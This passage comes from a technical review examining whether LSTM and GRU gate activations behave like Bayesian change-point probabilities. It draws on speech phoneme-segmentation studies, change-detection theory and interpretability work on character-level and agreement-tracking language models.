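| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

An observation with $S = 1$ is equally probable under the prior and the current belief, so it leaves the probability of a change at the hazard rate. This is true even of an extreme reading, if it is equally improbable under both. At $S = 20$, a change is about as likely as not if the hazard rate is 0.05, but still unlikely if it is 0.01.

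### The same formula as a gate

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $mS$ gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + 1/(mS)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln m + \ln S)}} = \sigma(\ln m + \ln S)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid of the LSTM's gates. If the weighted sum inside a gate equalled $\ln m + \ln S$, the gate's value would be $\gamma$. In a GRU, an update gate of $1-\gamma$ would then keep the old state in proportion to the probability that nothing has changed.

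The gate's bias could include the constant $\ln m$. For a hazard rate of 0.05, this constant is −2.94, which is also the starting bias that Tallec and Ollivier's recipe gives an input gate for a memory of 20 steps. The two formulas agree whenever the memory time equals the average gap between changes, $1/H$. So an input gate with a baseline value near 0.05 might reflect a sensible prior for changes every 20 steps, or it might never have moved from its starting value.

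The other term, $\ln S$, has to come from the data. Garner and Tong (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Recurrence in Neural Networks*, recall an older result that makes this easy in one case. If the observations come from one of two normal distributions with the same spread, the logarithm of the probability ratio is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For the machine that wears out, with readings around 1.0 or 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the logarithm is $2y - 2.5$. With a hazard rate of 0.01, a gate of

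$$\sigma(2y - 7.1)$$

is the exact probability that a machine known to have been healthy an hour ago is now worn. It is 0.016 for a reading of 1.5 and 0.25 for a freak reading of 3.0.

The phrase "known to have been healthy" matters. In the next hour the starting odds are different, because they include what the last reading showed, so a fixed bias is no longer right. Garner and Tong therefore feed the previous probability back into the sum, as log odds. They also derive a forget gate $z$ as the probability that the earlier context is still relevant. If a feature had probability $h$ at the last step and has base rate $p$, its probability before the new observation is

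$$z\,h + (1-z)\,p$$

With $h = 0.9$, $p = 0.1$ and $z = 0.25$, this is 0.3. The probabilistic reading of a gate is exact here, but it required redesigning the network. Even then, the log odds made training unstable because they go to infinity as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the researchers had to approximate them.

### Mixing beliefs and mixing memories

Garner and Tong's mixture works because a single number can fully describe a belief about a yes-or-no feature. Describing a belief about an average reading takes a whole distribution. Suppose many readings near 1.0 are followed by a 3.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The exact belief then has two peaks, one near 1.0 and one near 3.0. A memory that averaged the two centres would hold only 2.0, which is a reasonable single guess for the next reading but an improbable value for the average whether or not a change occurred. Another reading near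 3.0 should nearly eliminate the lower peak, but a memory that holds only 2.0 cannot make that update because it has not kept the two peaks separate.

The mixture of two normal distributions is not normal, so in general the exact belief needs more memory with every step. Liakoni and colleagues propose several approximations with fixed memory. One of them averages the logarithms of the two beliefs, which for many common distributions amounts to averaging the stored numbers, much as a gated cell does. For a mean, those numbers are a running sum and a count. Suppose 20 readings average 1.0, so the sum and the count are both 20, and a reading of 3.0 arrives with $\gamma = 0.5$. If we ignore the prior's small contribution, the algorithm halves both numbers, then adds 3 to the sum and 1 to the count, giving 13 and 11.

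The estimate rises from 1.0 to only 1.18, compared with 1.10 without forgetting. Forgetting has a larger effect later, because the next reading will have a weight of 1/12 instead of 1/22. In LSTM terms, this is a forget gate of $1-\gamma$ and an input gate fixed at 1. An algorithm can therefore respond to a change by adjusting only its forget gate. In simulations with a shifting mean, this approximation came very close to exact inference overall, but Liakoni and colleagues note that they have no evidence beyond simulations that it always will.

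Even a correct change probability is different from the *effective learning rate*, which is how far a prediction moves after an observation, divided by the prediction error. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, set out a simplified Bayesian model in which the learning rate is

$$\alpha = \omega + \tau - \omega\tau$$

Here $\omega$ is the change probability, calculated with the same formula as $\gamma$, and $\tau$ is the uncertainty of the current estimate as a share of total uncertainty. If a change is about as likely as not ($\omega = 0.51$) and the old estimate was fairly certain ($\tau = 0.05$), the learning rate is 0.53. If a change is unlikely ($\omega = 0.05$) but the estimate rests on very few observations ($\tau = 0.5$), the learning rate is 0.525. A gate that matched the ideal learning rate would therefore have almost the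 same value in both situations. It would also stay fairly open for some steps after a change, while the new estimate was still uncertain.

A system can also change its overall learning rate by reweighting components whose own rates are fixed. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, combined several delta rules, each of which moves its prediction by a fixed fraction of the latest error. With two rules, the slow one has most of the weight during stable periods. At a change point the weight switches abruptly to the fast rule, then returns to the slow one once the estimate has settled. With 18 rules and binary data at a hazard rate of 0.05, the mean squared error was 0.041, compared with 0.037 for the full Bayesian model. Adding a second rule to the first gave most of the possible improvement. An LSTM could imitate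 the two-rule version with two cells whose forget and input gates stay constant, if later parts of the network shifted weight between them.

Explicit change-point systems can instead keep several possible histories in memory. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this for a drone that drops its load in mid-flight. It maintains a small set of hypotheses about when changes occurred, each with its own model of the drone's dynamics. If a hypothesis includes a change, *ARCADE* weakens the old belief within it without erasing that belief. An LSTM's many cells can hold several estimates, but its equations do not assign a history to each cell or a probability to each history.

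### Why a trained gate need not equal γ

The mixing formula has one $\gamma$, whereas an LSTM layer has many forget and input gates, and no rule relates their values. If half the forget gates close, that could mean a 50% chance of a change or a definite change in half of the features, and the equations don't determine which.

To count as a probability, a gate would also have to be calibrated, so that a change has occurred in about 30% of the steps where the gate is at 0.3. Training does not enforce this, because different gate values can give the same output. An input gate of 0.6 with a candidate of 0.4 adds 0.24 to a cell, and so does an input gate of 0.3 with a candidate of 0.8. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares gates to soft switches. This comparison fits what a gate does to the memory, but a half-open gate does not necessarily mean a 50% chance that a change has occurred.

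Another obstacle is that surprise depends on the current belief. A vibration reading of 1.5 is mildly surprising after a long run of readings near 1.0 but ordinary after a run near 1.5. A gate computed from the reading alone has the same value in both cases. LSTM gates also receive the previous hidden state, so they can use the past, but only as part of a weighted sum. When the predictions are normal distributions, $\ln S$ contains the squared error $(y-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the current prediction. If the hidden state carries $\mu$, the sum can include $y-\mu$ but not its square. Such a gate opens for an unexpectedly high reading and closes further for an unexpectedly low one. The network would need a second gate for low readings, or a lower layer that computes the size of the error.

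Some recent language models have gates without even this link to memory. They store associations between keys and values in a matrix, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) they correct the value stored under the current key. A gate called the write strength sets the size of the correction. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, note that two such designs, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, serve in the open-weight models Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. In both, as Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, explain, the write strength depends only on the representation of the current token. Suppose a text places someone in Paris and later in Rome. The correction is larger because Rome differs from the stored Paris, but the mismatch itself does not change the write strength. (In a deep network, the token's representation already includes some context from lower layers, so a higher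 layer's gate may respond to the mismatch indirectly.)

Both papers add a running measure of uncertainty, in the manner of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. In the simplest case, the write strength becomes

$$\beta = \frac{\rho}{\rho + s}$$

where $\rho$ is the uncertainty of the memory and $s$ is the noise in the observation. Faster change in the world raises $\rho$ and calls for stronger writes, while noisier observations call for weaker ones. With 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters, Bui and colleagues' models predicted text better than the other recurrent designs they tested. But a high value of $\beta$ means that the memory is uncertain or the new information reliable, which can be true when nothing has changed. Hejabi and colleagues deliberately keep the current estimate out of the calculation, so that their system can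 work out the write strengths separately from the memory. Their gate therefore responds to conditions in which change is *likely*, and does not test whether the new observation contradicts what the memory holds.

### How long detection takes

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads may have risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the prior odds that it has are 1 to 19. Each head is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the chance has risen, so it multiplies the odds by 1.8. Five heads in a row multiply them by $1.8^5 \approx 18.9$, which brings them almost to even. Each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cancels nearly three heads. Even if the chance has risen, some tosses will usually land tails, so reaching even odds takes about eight tosses on average.

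This example assumes a single possible change before the first toss. If the change can instead happen at any toss with a hazard rate of 0.05, the possibility of a recent change keeps adding to the odds. The recursion is

$$\tilde p_t = p_t + (1-p_t)H, \qquad \frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{\tilde p_t}{1-\tilde p_t}\times\frac{P(y_{t+1}\mid\text{changed})}{P(y_{t+1}\mid\text{unchanged})}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the change has happened by toss $t$. Starting from zero, four heads in a row now bring it to 56%.

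A gate computed from the current toss alone could never reach a high probability of change, because the strongest evidence it can receive is one head, which raises a 5% probability to 9%. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in the Shewhart chart, a classic quality-control method that compares each new observation with a threshold and ignores earlier ones. Its successor, CUSUM, adds up the evidence and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. If an LSTM did something similar, the evidence would accumulate in its cells, and a gate could respond only after the cells had changed.

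The delay depends on how many false alarms one accepts. Five heads in a row have a 1 in 32 chance with a fair coin. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(1/\text{false-alarm rate})}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average log evidence per observation after the change. For the coin, $D$ is 0.37. Allowing one false alarm per thousand tosses gives a delay of about 19 tosses, and allowing one per million about 38. Smaller changes take longer to detect. Xie and colleagues show a simulated series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples. CUSUM with one threshold detects the shift 60 samples later. Halving the threshold would make detection faster, but would also raise a false alarm at sample 112.

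If a change can be detected only as evidence builds up slowly, a gate that responds to the change should move some time after it happens. A gate that moves at the exact moment of the change is probably responding to something more obvious in the input.

### Dating a change afterwards

These methods are online, meaning they use only the data available so far. Retrospective methods also use later data to estimate when the change happened, and can give very different answers. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 and the coin lands tails, heads, tails, tails and then heads eight times in a row. After the sixth toss, which is the second head of that streak, the online probability that the coin has changed is 25%. After all twelve tosses, the probability that it had changed by the sixth is 73%, because the later heads are also evidence about whether it had changed by then.

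The exact time of the change stays uncertain for longer than whether a change has occurred. After the twelfth toss, the probability that the coin has changed is 95%, but the most likely starting point, the first head of the streak, has a probability of only 39%.

An ordinary LSTM that reads from left to right can make only online inferences. Garner and Tong's probabilistic network also has a backward pass, which revises earlier probabilities in the light of later ones:

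$$h'_{t-1} = (1-z)\,h_{t-1} + z\,h'_t$$

Here $h$ is the online probability and $h'$ the revised one. The backward pass carries the later conclusion back to the earlier step if the context probably continued between steps ($z$ near 1), and leaves the earlier probability unchanged if the context probably ended ($z$ near 0). On TIMIT, a standard speech dataset, a network with this backward pass recognised phonemes significantly better than a left-to-right GRU with the same number of parameters.

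People who mark the boundaries in a recording usually have access to the whole recording, so their marks are retrospective too. If a boundary becomes clear only from the sound that follows it, we should expect a left-to-right network's gates to lag behind the mark.

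## Do gate activations line up with boundaries in speech?

Speech offers the most direct test of the common reading. The latent state is the phoneme a speaker is producing, which changes about every 80 milliseconds in TIMIT, and phoneticians have marked the changes by hand. Two studies, from 2016 and 2017, compared the average gate values of trained networks with phoneme boundaries. In both, these values changed at the boundaries, though it is less clear why.

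### A network that receives the boundaries as input

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, studied a network that turned text into speech. Every 5 milliseconds, it received a description of the text and output numbers describing the sound. It had a layer of 256 LSTM units, and they trained it on 2,400 utterances by one British speaker. They averaged the 256 forget gates at each step and found that the average peaked at phoneme boundaries.

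They did not find this surprising, because the input already contains the boundaries. Of its 601 numbers, 592 are yes-or-no features, such as the identity of the current and neighbouring phonemes, and the other nine include the position of the current step within the phoneme. The plotted average fell steadily during each phoneme and rose again at the next. A position feature that counts up through each phoneme and then restarts could alone produce this sawtooth, if the gate activations fall as the feature rises. So the gates line up with the phoneme boundaries, but the network did not have to detect those boundaries itself.

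The peaks are also the opposite of what a reset would produce, because they mean the network retained most of its memory at the boundaries. One possible reason is that neighbouring speech sounds blend into each other, so the sound just after a boundary depends on what came before it. Wu and King did not test this explanation.

They did test whether the network needs each gate. They trained versions with the input, output or forget gate fixed at 1, and one without peepholes (direct connections from the cell state to the gates). Only removing the forget gate did much harm, raising the distortion of the sound spectrum from 4.14 to 4.68 decibels, while every other version stayed at or below 4.18. Thirty native English speakers then compared pairs of synthetic utterances. They preferred the full LSTM to the version without a forget gate by 74.3% to 20.3%, and had no significant preference between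 the full LSTM and any other version.

This intervention shows that the forget gate matters for the output, but not that its peaks do. Fixing the gate at 1 restores the original 1997 design, so the damage may come from the network being unable to forget at all. A fairer test of the timing would fix the gate at a value such as 0.9, which allows steady forgetting but no response to boundaries. Wu and King did not include such a version.

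They built a simplified LSTM with only a forget gate $f$, using $1-f$ in place of the input gate. Its recurrent layer had half as many parameters as the full LSTM's. Listeners rated it about equal to the full LSTM (45.3% to 46.5%), but they preferred the LSTM without peepholes to the simplified one.

### A network that receives only sound

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of boundaries in the input by training networks on sound alone. They used TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 recorded English utterances, with 4,620 for training and 1,680 for testing. Each network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. It received one frame at a time (a 10-millisecond step of the recording, described by 39 numbers), passed it through a recurrent layer of 32 LSTM or GRU units, and was trained to output the same 39 numbers.

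This task is easier than prediction because the network has just received the frame it has to reproduce. Earlier frames may help a little, but reproducing the current one doesn't depend much on detecting that a phoneme has ended. The best argument for expecting gates to mark changes was that old readings become a poor guide to the next one after a change. That argument has little force here, so if the gates still move at boundaries, the cause is probably something else.

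To turn the gates into a boundary detector, Wang and colleagues averaged each kind of gate over all the units and took the difference between neighbouring steps:

$$\Delta \bar g_t = \bar g_{t+1} - \bar g_t$$

They marked a boundary wherever this difference exceeded a threshold and was larger than at the steps just before and after. A mark counted as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of a true boundary.

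### Scoring the marks

Two common measures of such a detector are precision, the share of its marks that are correct, and recall, the share of true boundaries that it finds. Both can mislead, as Wang and colleagues showed with a guesser that ignores the sound and marks a boundary every 40 milliseconds. Its recall is 99.99%, because no point in a recording is more than 20 milliseconds from a mark. Its precision is still 55.13%, because the tolerance windows cover so much of the recording. The F1-score, the usual combination of the two, is a respectable 71.07%.

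Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, calculated that windows of 20 milliseconds on either side of each boundary take in 45% of TIMIT's audio. They proposed the R-value, which penalises surplus marks. It starts from the degree of over-segmentation,

$$\text{OS} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} - 1$$

and combines two distances:

$$r_1 = \sqrt{(1-\text{recall})^2 + \text{OS}^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\text{recall} - 1 - \text{OS}}{\sqrt 2}$$

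$$\text{R-value} = 1 - \frac{|r_1| + |r_2|}{2}$$

$r_1$ is the distance from a perfect result, with full recall and no over-segmentation. $|r_2|$ is the distance from the nearest result with no false marks. For the 40-millisecond guesser, over-segmentation is 0.9999/0.5513 − 1 ≈ 0.814. Recall is almost perfect, so $r_1$ is also about 0.814 and $|r_2|$ is about 0.575. The R-value is then 1 − (0.814 + 0.575)/2 ≈ 0.305. Wang and colleagues report 30.53%, which agrees apart from rounding.

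Marking a boundary every 80 milliseconds is a harder baseline to beat because it produces roughly the right number of boundaries. Its R-value is 62.17, so a score in the sixties is very weak evidence that a method detects boundaries. The table compares this baseline with the gates and two rival methods. For the noisy column, Wang and colleagues added white noise to the recordings.

| Source of the marks | R-value, clean speech | R-value, noisy speech |
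|---|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 | 81.22 |
| Clustering of frames, no network | 81.61 | 80.41 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 | not reported |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 | not reported |
| Prediction error of a recurrent network | 76.10 | 73.65 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 | not reported |
| A mark every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 | not reported |

If a detector makes exactly as many marks as there are boundaries, precision equals recall, and an R-value of 82.54 means that about 80% of the marks are correct. The equivalent figures are 78% for clustering, 76% for the LSTM forget gate and 56% for the 80-millisecond guesser. The forget and update gates therefore carry information about the boundaries, but this method can extract none from the output gate.

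However, the LSTM forget gate does worse than clustering, which groups similar neighbouring frames and involves no training or memory. The GRU update gate beats clustering by less than one point, and that advantage depends on how the methods were scored. Wang and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported the best result for each method. The networks learned without boundary labels, but choosing the best threshold requires them, so the scores are probably a little higher than the methods would achieve on new recordings.

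The rule for matching marks to boundaries also affects the scores. In TIMIT, 21.9% of boundaries are less than 40 milliseconds apart, so one mark can be close enough to match two boundaries. *Phoneme Segmentation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Strgar and Harwath, 2022) compared a lenient rule, which lets one mark or boundary count more than once, with a strict rule that forbids this. In its tests without human labels, the scores differed by 5–7%. The scores in the table presumably all follow one rule, but a different rule could easily reverse a lead of 0.93 points.

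### Which way do the gates move?

The detector marks *rises* in the average gate. A rise in the forget gate near a boundary could mean that the network starts to retain more, as in Wu and King's plot, or that the gate is recovering from a brief reset. Suppose the average forget gate is 0.8, drops to 0.3 for a single frame at the boundary and then returns to 0.8. The differences are −0.5 and then +0.5, so the detector marks the recovery. That mark is only 10 milliseconds late and counts as correct. A high R-value is therefore compatible with either explanation.

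The input gate has a related problem. Wang and colleagues observed that its average looks like an upside-down version of the GRU gates' curves, which resemble the forget gate's. If so, it falls when the forget gate rises, and a detector that looks for rises will tend to miss its response. They don't mention flipping the input gate's sign, so its score of 70.75 may understate what it contains. The link between the two gates is not peculiar to autoencoders. In *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Miao and colleagues had already found that the input and forget gates are correlated in an LSTM for speech recognition. Movement in both gates at once therefore adds little confidence beyond movement in one.

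The curve of the GRU's update gate resembles that of the LSTM's forget gate, which keeps the old state when its value is near 1. But Wang and colleagues write the GRU's state update as $(1-z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t\tilde h_t$, so an update gate near 1 replaces the old state. This is puzzling because, read literally, it means the GRU overwrites its memory at the moments when the LSTM preserves it.

The software probably explains this. *Gate Activation Signals*, the code that Wang, Chung and Lee published for the study, uses TensorFlow 1.1.0. In a later release from the same series, *rnn_cell_impl.py* computes the new state as `u * state + (1 - u) * c`, where `u` is the update gate and `c` the candidate. The documentation for a related GRU design, *tf.contrib.cudnn_rnn.CudnnCompatibleGRUCell*, gives the same formula. Under this formula, an update gate value near 1 keeps the old state, and the two curves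 resemble each other because the gates do the same job. This assumes that version 1.1.0 used the same formula and that the researchers kept it when they adapted the cell to output its gates. If both are true, the paper's equation swaps `u` and `1 - u` relative to the network they ran, and the update gate needs no conversion here.

### Acoustic change without phonemes

When one phoneme gives way to another, the sound usually changes as well. A gate might respond to this change without the network representing phonemes in any way. The gate equation makes such a response likely. For small changes, the difference in a forget gate between neighbouring steps is approximately

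$$\Delta f \approx f(1-f)\,\big[\,W_f\,\Delta x + U_f\,\Delta h\,\big]$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the input and $\Delta h$ the change in the previous hidden state. The first term is simply a weighted measure of how much the sound has changed. Traditional methods of finding phoneme boundaries look for peaks in measures of this kind.

The input also makes boundaries easier to detect. When 39 numbers describe each frame of speech, 13 normally summarise the current spectrum and 26 give its rate of change and acceleration. A gate can then respond to the speed of acoustic change without comparing frames itself. Many of the gate responses fall within two frames of a boundary, whereas a gate that had to accumulate evidence of a new phoneme should lag behind it. The rates are normally calculated partly from a few later frames, which could help explain why the gates respond so promptly.

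Networks without gates also find the boundaries. Kreuk, Keshet and Adi (2020), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Phoneme Segmentation*, trained a convolutional network, which processes overlapping 30-millisecond windows of sound and carries no memory from step to step. Training makes the representations of adjacent windows similar and those of randomly chosen, more distant windows dissimilar, and the detector marks a boundary where adjacent windows differ sharply. The detector achieved an R-value of 86.02 on TIMIT, higher than any of the gates. Adding a component that takes in a longer context made the results worse. Most of the information needed to find a boundary therefore seems to be in the sound immediately around it.

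Kreuk and colleagues also repeated the gate method on Buckeye, a second collection of English speech, after checking that their version gave results on TIMIT comparable to the published ones. It scored 74.83, compared with 79.69 for the convolutional network. So the alignment between gates and boundaries does carry over to other recordings, although the score is lower. (The TIMIT score that they quote for the gate method, 83.16, belongs to a combination of gates and prediction error, so the Buckeye score may too.)

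By 2022, the best boundary detectors no longer relied on recurrent gates. That year, Strgar and Harwath trained a detector on top of HuBERT, a speech model based on the transformer, which has no recurrent gates. They used the convolutional network's predictions as labels. The detector reached an R-value of 90.98 on TIMIT under the lenient matching rule and 84.45 under the strict one.

None of this proves that the gates in the 2017 study respond only to acoustic change. One test would be to look at the vowel in "ride", whose sound changes considerably within a single phoneme. A gate's activation should change during the vowel if it tracks acoustic change, but stay steady if it tracks phonemes. Wang and colleagues report a single score for all boundaries, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. They also don't report results for an untrained network, or for gates matched against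 boundaries shifted or shuffled in time. Their main signal is an average over 32 units, so it could hide a few that do something more specific.

### Gates at the edges of words

Written characters avoid the problem of gradual acoustic change, and Chinese has no spaces between words. *Generating Chinese Classical Poems with RNN Encoder-Decoder* (2016) describes a GRU network trained to write poems one character at a time, and examines how its averaged gate values change between neighbouring characters. In one line, for instance, the first four characters form two words, meaning roughly "one cry" and "autumn geese". The changes in the gates roughly followed the division into words.

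The update gate in this network changed in the direction that the common reading predicts. A value near 1 originally meant write, and the value tended to rise between words. If 1 instead means keep, the value tended to fall there, so the network kept less of its old state when a new word began. This is the opposite of Wu and King's result. However, the evidence is a plot of example lines with no score, and the developers call the match rough. Some characters also begin words more often than others, so a gate could partly follow word boundaries by responding to which character it receives.

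*Learning to Segment Inputs for NMT Favors Character-Level Processing* (2018) found similar patterns in GRU networks that translate text character by character. These networks performed as well as or better than one that learns to divide its input into segments. The paper suggests that this is because ordinary gates already allow a network to segment text implicitly. The average gate values showed regular patterns within words, but in longer words they also declined gradually with length, so a low value could reflect a character's position as well as a boundary. Also, in text with spaces, the boundary is itself a character in the input.

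In both cases, a reader can match the gates' pattern to words, but neither result establishes that the network uses this pattern to determine where a word ends.

### Prediction error as a rival signal

Prediction error is another possible sign of change, and measuring it requires no access to the network's gates. If a recurrent network predicts each observation before it arrives, an unusually large error may mean that the process has changed. Elman noticed in 1990 that a network predicting text tends to make larger errors at the beginning of a word than in the middle.

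*Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* (2016) applied this idea to TIMIT with three models. The simplest was a Markov model, which sorted the frames into eight categories and predicted the next category by averaging the predictions from each of the last six frames. The other two were LSTMs, one trained on the same categories and one on the original sound features. All three models marked a boundary where the error peaked. The Markov model had the highest R-value, 76.4, followed by 75.3 for the LSTM on sound features and 74.6 for the LSTM on categories. A more lenient matching rule raised all three by 3 to 4 points and left the order unchanged. The LSTMs' longer, gated memory therefore gave no overall advantage in locating boundaries.

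When the LSTM on sound features marked boundaries only at its largest prediction errors, its precision could reach 90% at a recall of 40%. The suggested reason is that its error reflects both the statistical patterns of speech and the size of the acoustic change. Prediction error is therefore open to the same objection as the gates, because a large jump in the sound produces a large error whether or not the phoneme has changed.

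In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the GRU update gate scored about six points higher than prediction error. They attributed the difference to the signals' shapes. The network was always predicting some of the 39 sound features badly, so the total error stayed smooth and marked too many boundaries. The gates of different units changed together more consistently, and their average had sharper peaks. Combining the two signals in a larger network raised the R-value from 76.10 for the error alone to 83.16, the best score in the study. The gates therefore added information that the error lacked, but the combination scored only 0.62 points higher than the autoencoder's update gate.

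Prediction error has another weakness. As Wang and colleagues point out, a network that predicted every frame perfectly would have no errors to mark the boundaries. If a machine always changed state after exactly 100 hours, a good enough network would learn to predict the change, and its error would stay low. In principle, a gate could still respond to the change. A single freak reading also causes a large error without any change of state.

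Outside speech, detectors built on LSTMs often rely on forecast errors. *Making Good on LSTMs' Unfulfilled Promise* (Philps, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2019) uses these errors in a system that picks shares in emerging markets. When a model's error rises above a threshold, the system treats this as a change of state, stores a copy of the model and trains a new one. If similar conditions return, it can reuse the stored copy. The rule works with an LSTM or with an ordinary network without gates. In simulations of 2006 to 2017, adding this memory improved the returns of both kinds of model to varying degrees. But nobody knows when the market's latent state changed, so better returns cannot show that the system dated the changes correctly.

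In *Online data-driven changepoint detection for high-dimensional dynamical systems*, Lin, Mengaldo and Maulik (2023) tried to detect clearer events. They simulated a two-dimensional fluid that is usually calm but has occasional bursts of activity, and compressed each snapshot into four numbers. An LSTM learned to forecast these numbers, and the detector signalled a burst when the forecast error exceeded a threshold. They compared the detector with Adams and MacKay's Bayesian method and with a simple threshold on the fluid's kinetic energy, on bursts that experts had labelled by hand.

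The best of three LSTM detectors had an F1-score of 93.88%. The Bayesian method reached 98.33% after Lin and colleagues moved its change points back by three snapshots to correct for its delay. The energy threshold, which doesn't need a neural network, scored 94.56%.

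## Can the gates of a single unit show when a state begins and ends?

The speech studies averaged gates over a whole layer, which could hide a unit that responds to a particular state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for such units in networks that read text one character at a time and predict the next. They trained some networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and others on the Linux kernel's source code.

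Several cells had a readable meaning. One started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next newline, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the bracketed condition of an "if" statement. One quote cell kept its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed the error back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues guessed that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

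Being inside a quotation is a state whose beginning and end are visible in the input. In plain text, the same character often opens and closes a quotation, so the network also has to track whether it is already inside one.

The plots show the cells' values but not their gates. This matters for the line counter because a cell can decay steadily with a constant forget gate slightly below 1. Only its return to a high value at the newline requires a change in the gates or the candidate.

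### What saturation counts leave out

Karpathy and colleagues measured the share of time each gate spent saturated on test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9.

Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues called these cells nearly perfect integrators because they add new content and lose almost none of the old. No cell had a forget gate that was consistently below 0.1, and no output gate was always open or always shut. Gates in the upper layers were often near 0 or 1, while those in the first layer mostly had intermediate values. This difference appeared in all the models, and the researchers struggled to explain it. The first layer of a GRU barely seemed to use its previous state, since its update gates were rarely near the value that preserves that state (converted here from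 the opposite convention).

Such counts can rule out some explanations. If a forget gate never falls below 0.9, the cell cannot be marking boundaries by closing it. But the counts don't show when a gate closes. Suppose two forget gates are each below 0.1 for 2% of the characters, and one closes at the end of every quotation while the other closes at random. Both would appear at the same point on a saturation plot.

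The threshold is also coarse. Forget gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, but if held constant, they give memory times of about 11 and 1,000 steps. A cell needs a typical forget gate of about 0.997 to keep half of its content through the 230-character quotation without rewriting it.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) repeated the counts on a GRU small enough that one plot could show every unit's gates for several sentence lengths. Several reset gates were near 0 much of the time, and one unit's gate seemed to depend on the length of the expression the network was reading. The paper calls such results "not easy to interpret".

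### Units that mark hidden boundaries

Quotation marks and newlines are easy to follow because they are characters in the text. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) removed the equivalent clue for words by training character-level networks on text without spaces. A classifier that read a single LSTM unit still found English word boundaries with an F1-score of 87.7, compared with 93.0 for one that read the whole layer. In a network without gates, the best unit reached only 65.6, although the whole layer reached 90.5. Both networks therefore had the information, but the LSTM concentrated more of it in a single unit. On a stricter test, with balanced data and words new to the classifier, accuracy was 77.5% using the single LSTM unit and 90.0% using the whole layer.

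*Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes a similar unit, which fires at the ends of words and morphemes (meaningful parts of words, such as "un-" or "-ness"). Both results concern the activity of units, which gates could have produced in several ways, including the steady accumulation that let the toy LSTM detect the worn machine with both gates fixed.

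Choosing units because they are easy to interpret is also risky. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) points out that most units have no clear interpretation, and cites evidence that the interpretable ones are no more important for a network's performance than the rest. A gate that is easy to interpret may therefore belong to a unit that hardly affects the output.

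### "The boy near the cars greets"

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by finding the units that mattered before looking at any gates. Their study is the best evidence that a single unit's gates can track a state from beginning to end.

An English verb has to agree with its subject, so we write "the boy near the cars greets", not "greet". To predict the verb, a network has to store the information that the subject is singular, even though the most recent noun is plural. The state here is the grammatical number of a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. It begins at "boy" and ends at "greets", and nothing in "near the cars" reveals it.

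The network had two layers of 650 LSTM units each and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, by fixing its activity at zero, and repeated the tests.

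Only two units, when ablated, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. Unit 776 had this effect when the subject was plural, and unit 988 when it was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
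| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | little change | little change |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10%. On a test set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect.

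Lakretz and colleagues then worked out how the gates of the singular unit *should* behave if it carries the number from subject to verb:

| Word the network reads | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | open (1) | closed (0) | | stores "singular" |
| near, the | closed (0) | open (1) | | unchanged |
| cars | closed (0) | open (1) | open (1) | unchanged, and passed on |

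At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell's previous value, and the input gate lets in the new one. The forget gate then preserves that value while the input gate blocks new input, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored number. The output gate opens at "cars", one step before the verb, because the network must predict the verb at that step. The stored value and the unit's weights to singular verbs are both negative, so their product is positive, which makes "greets" more probable.

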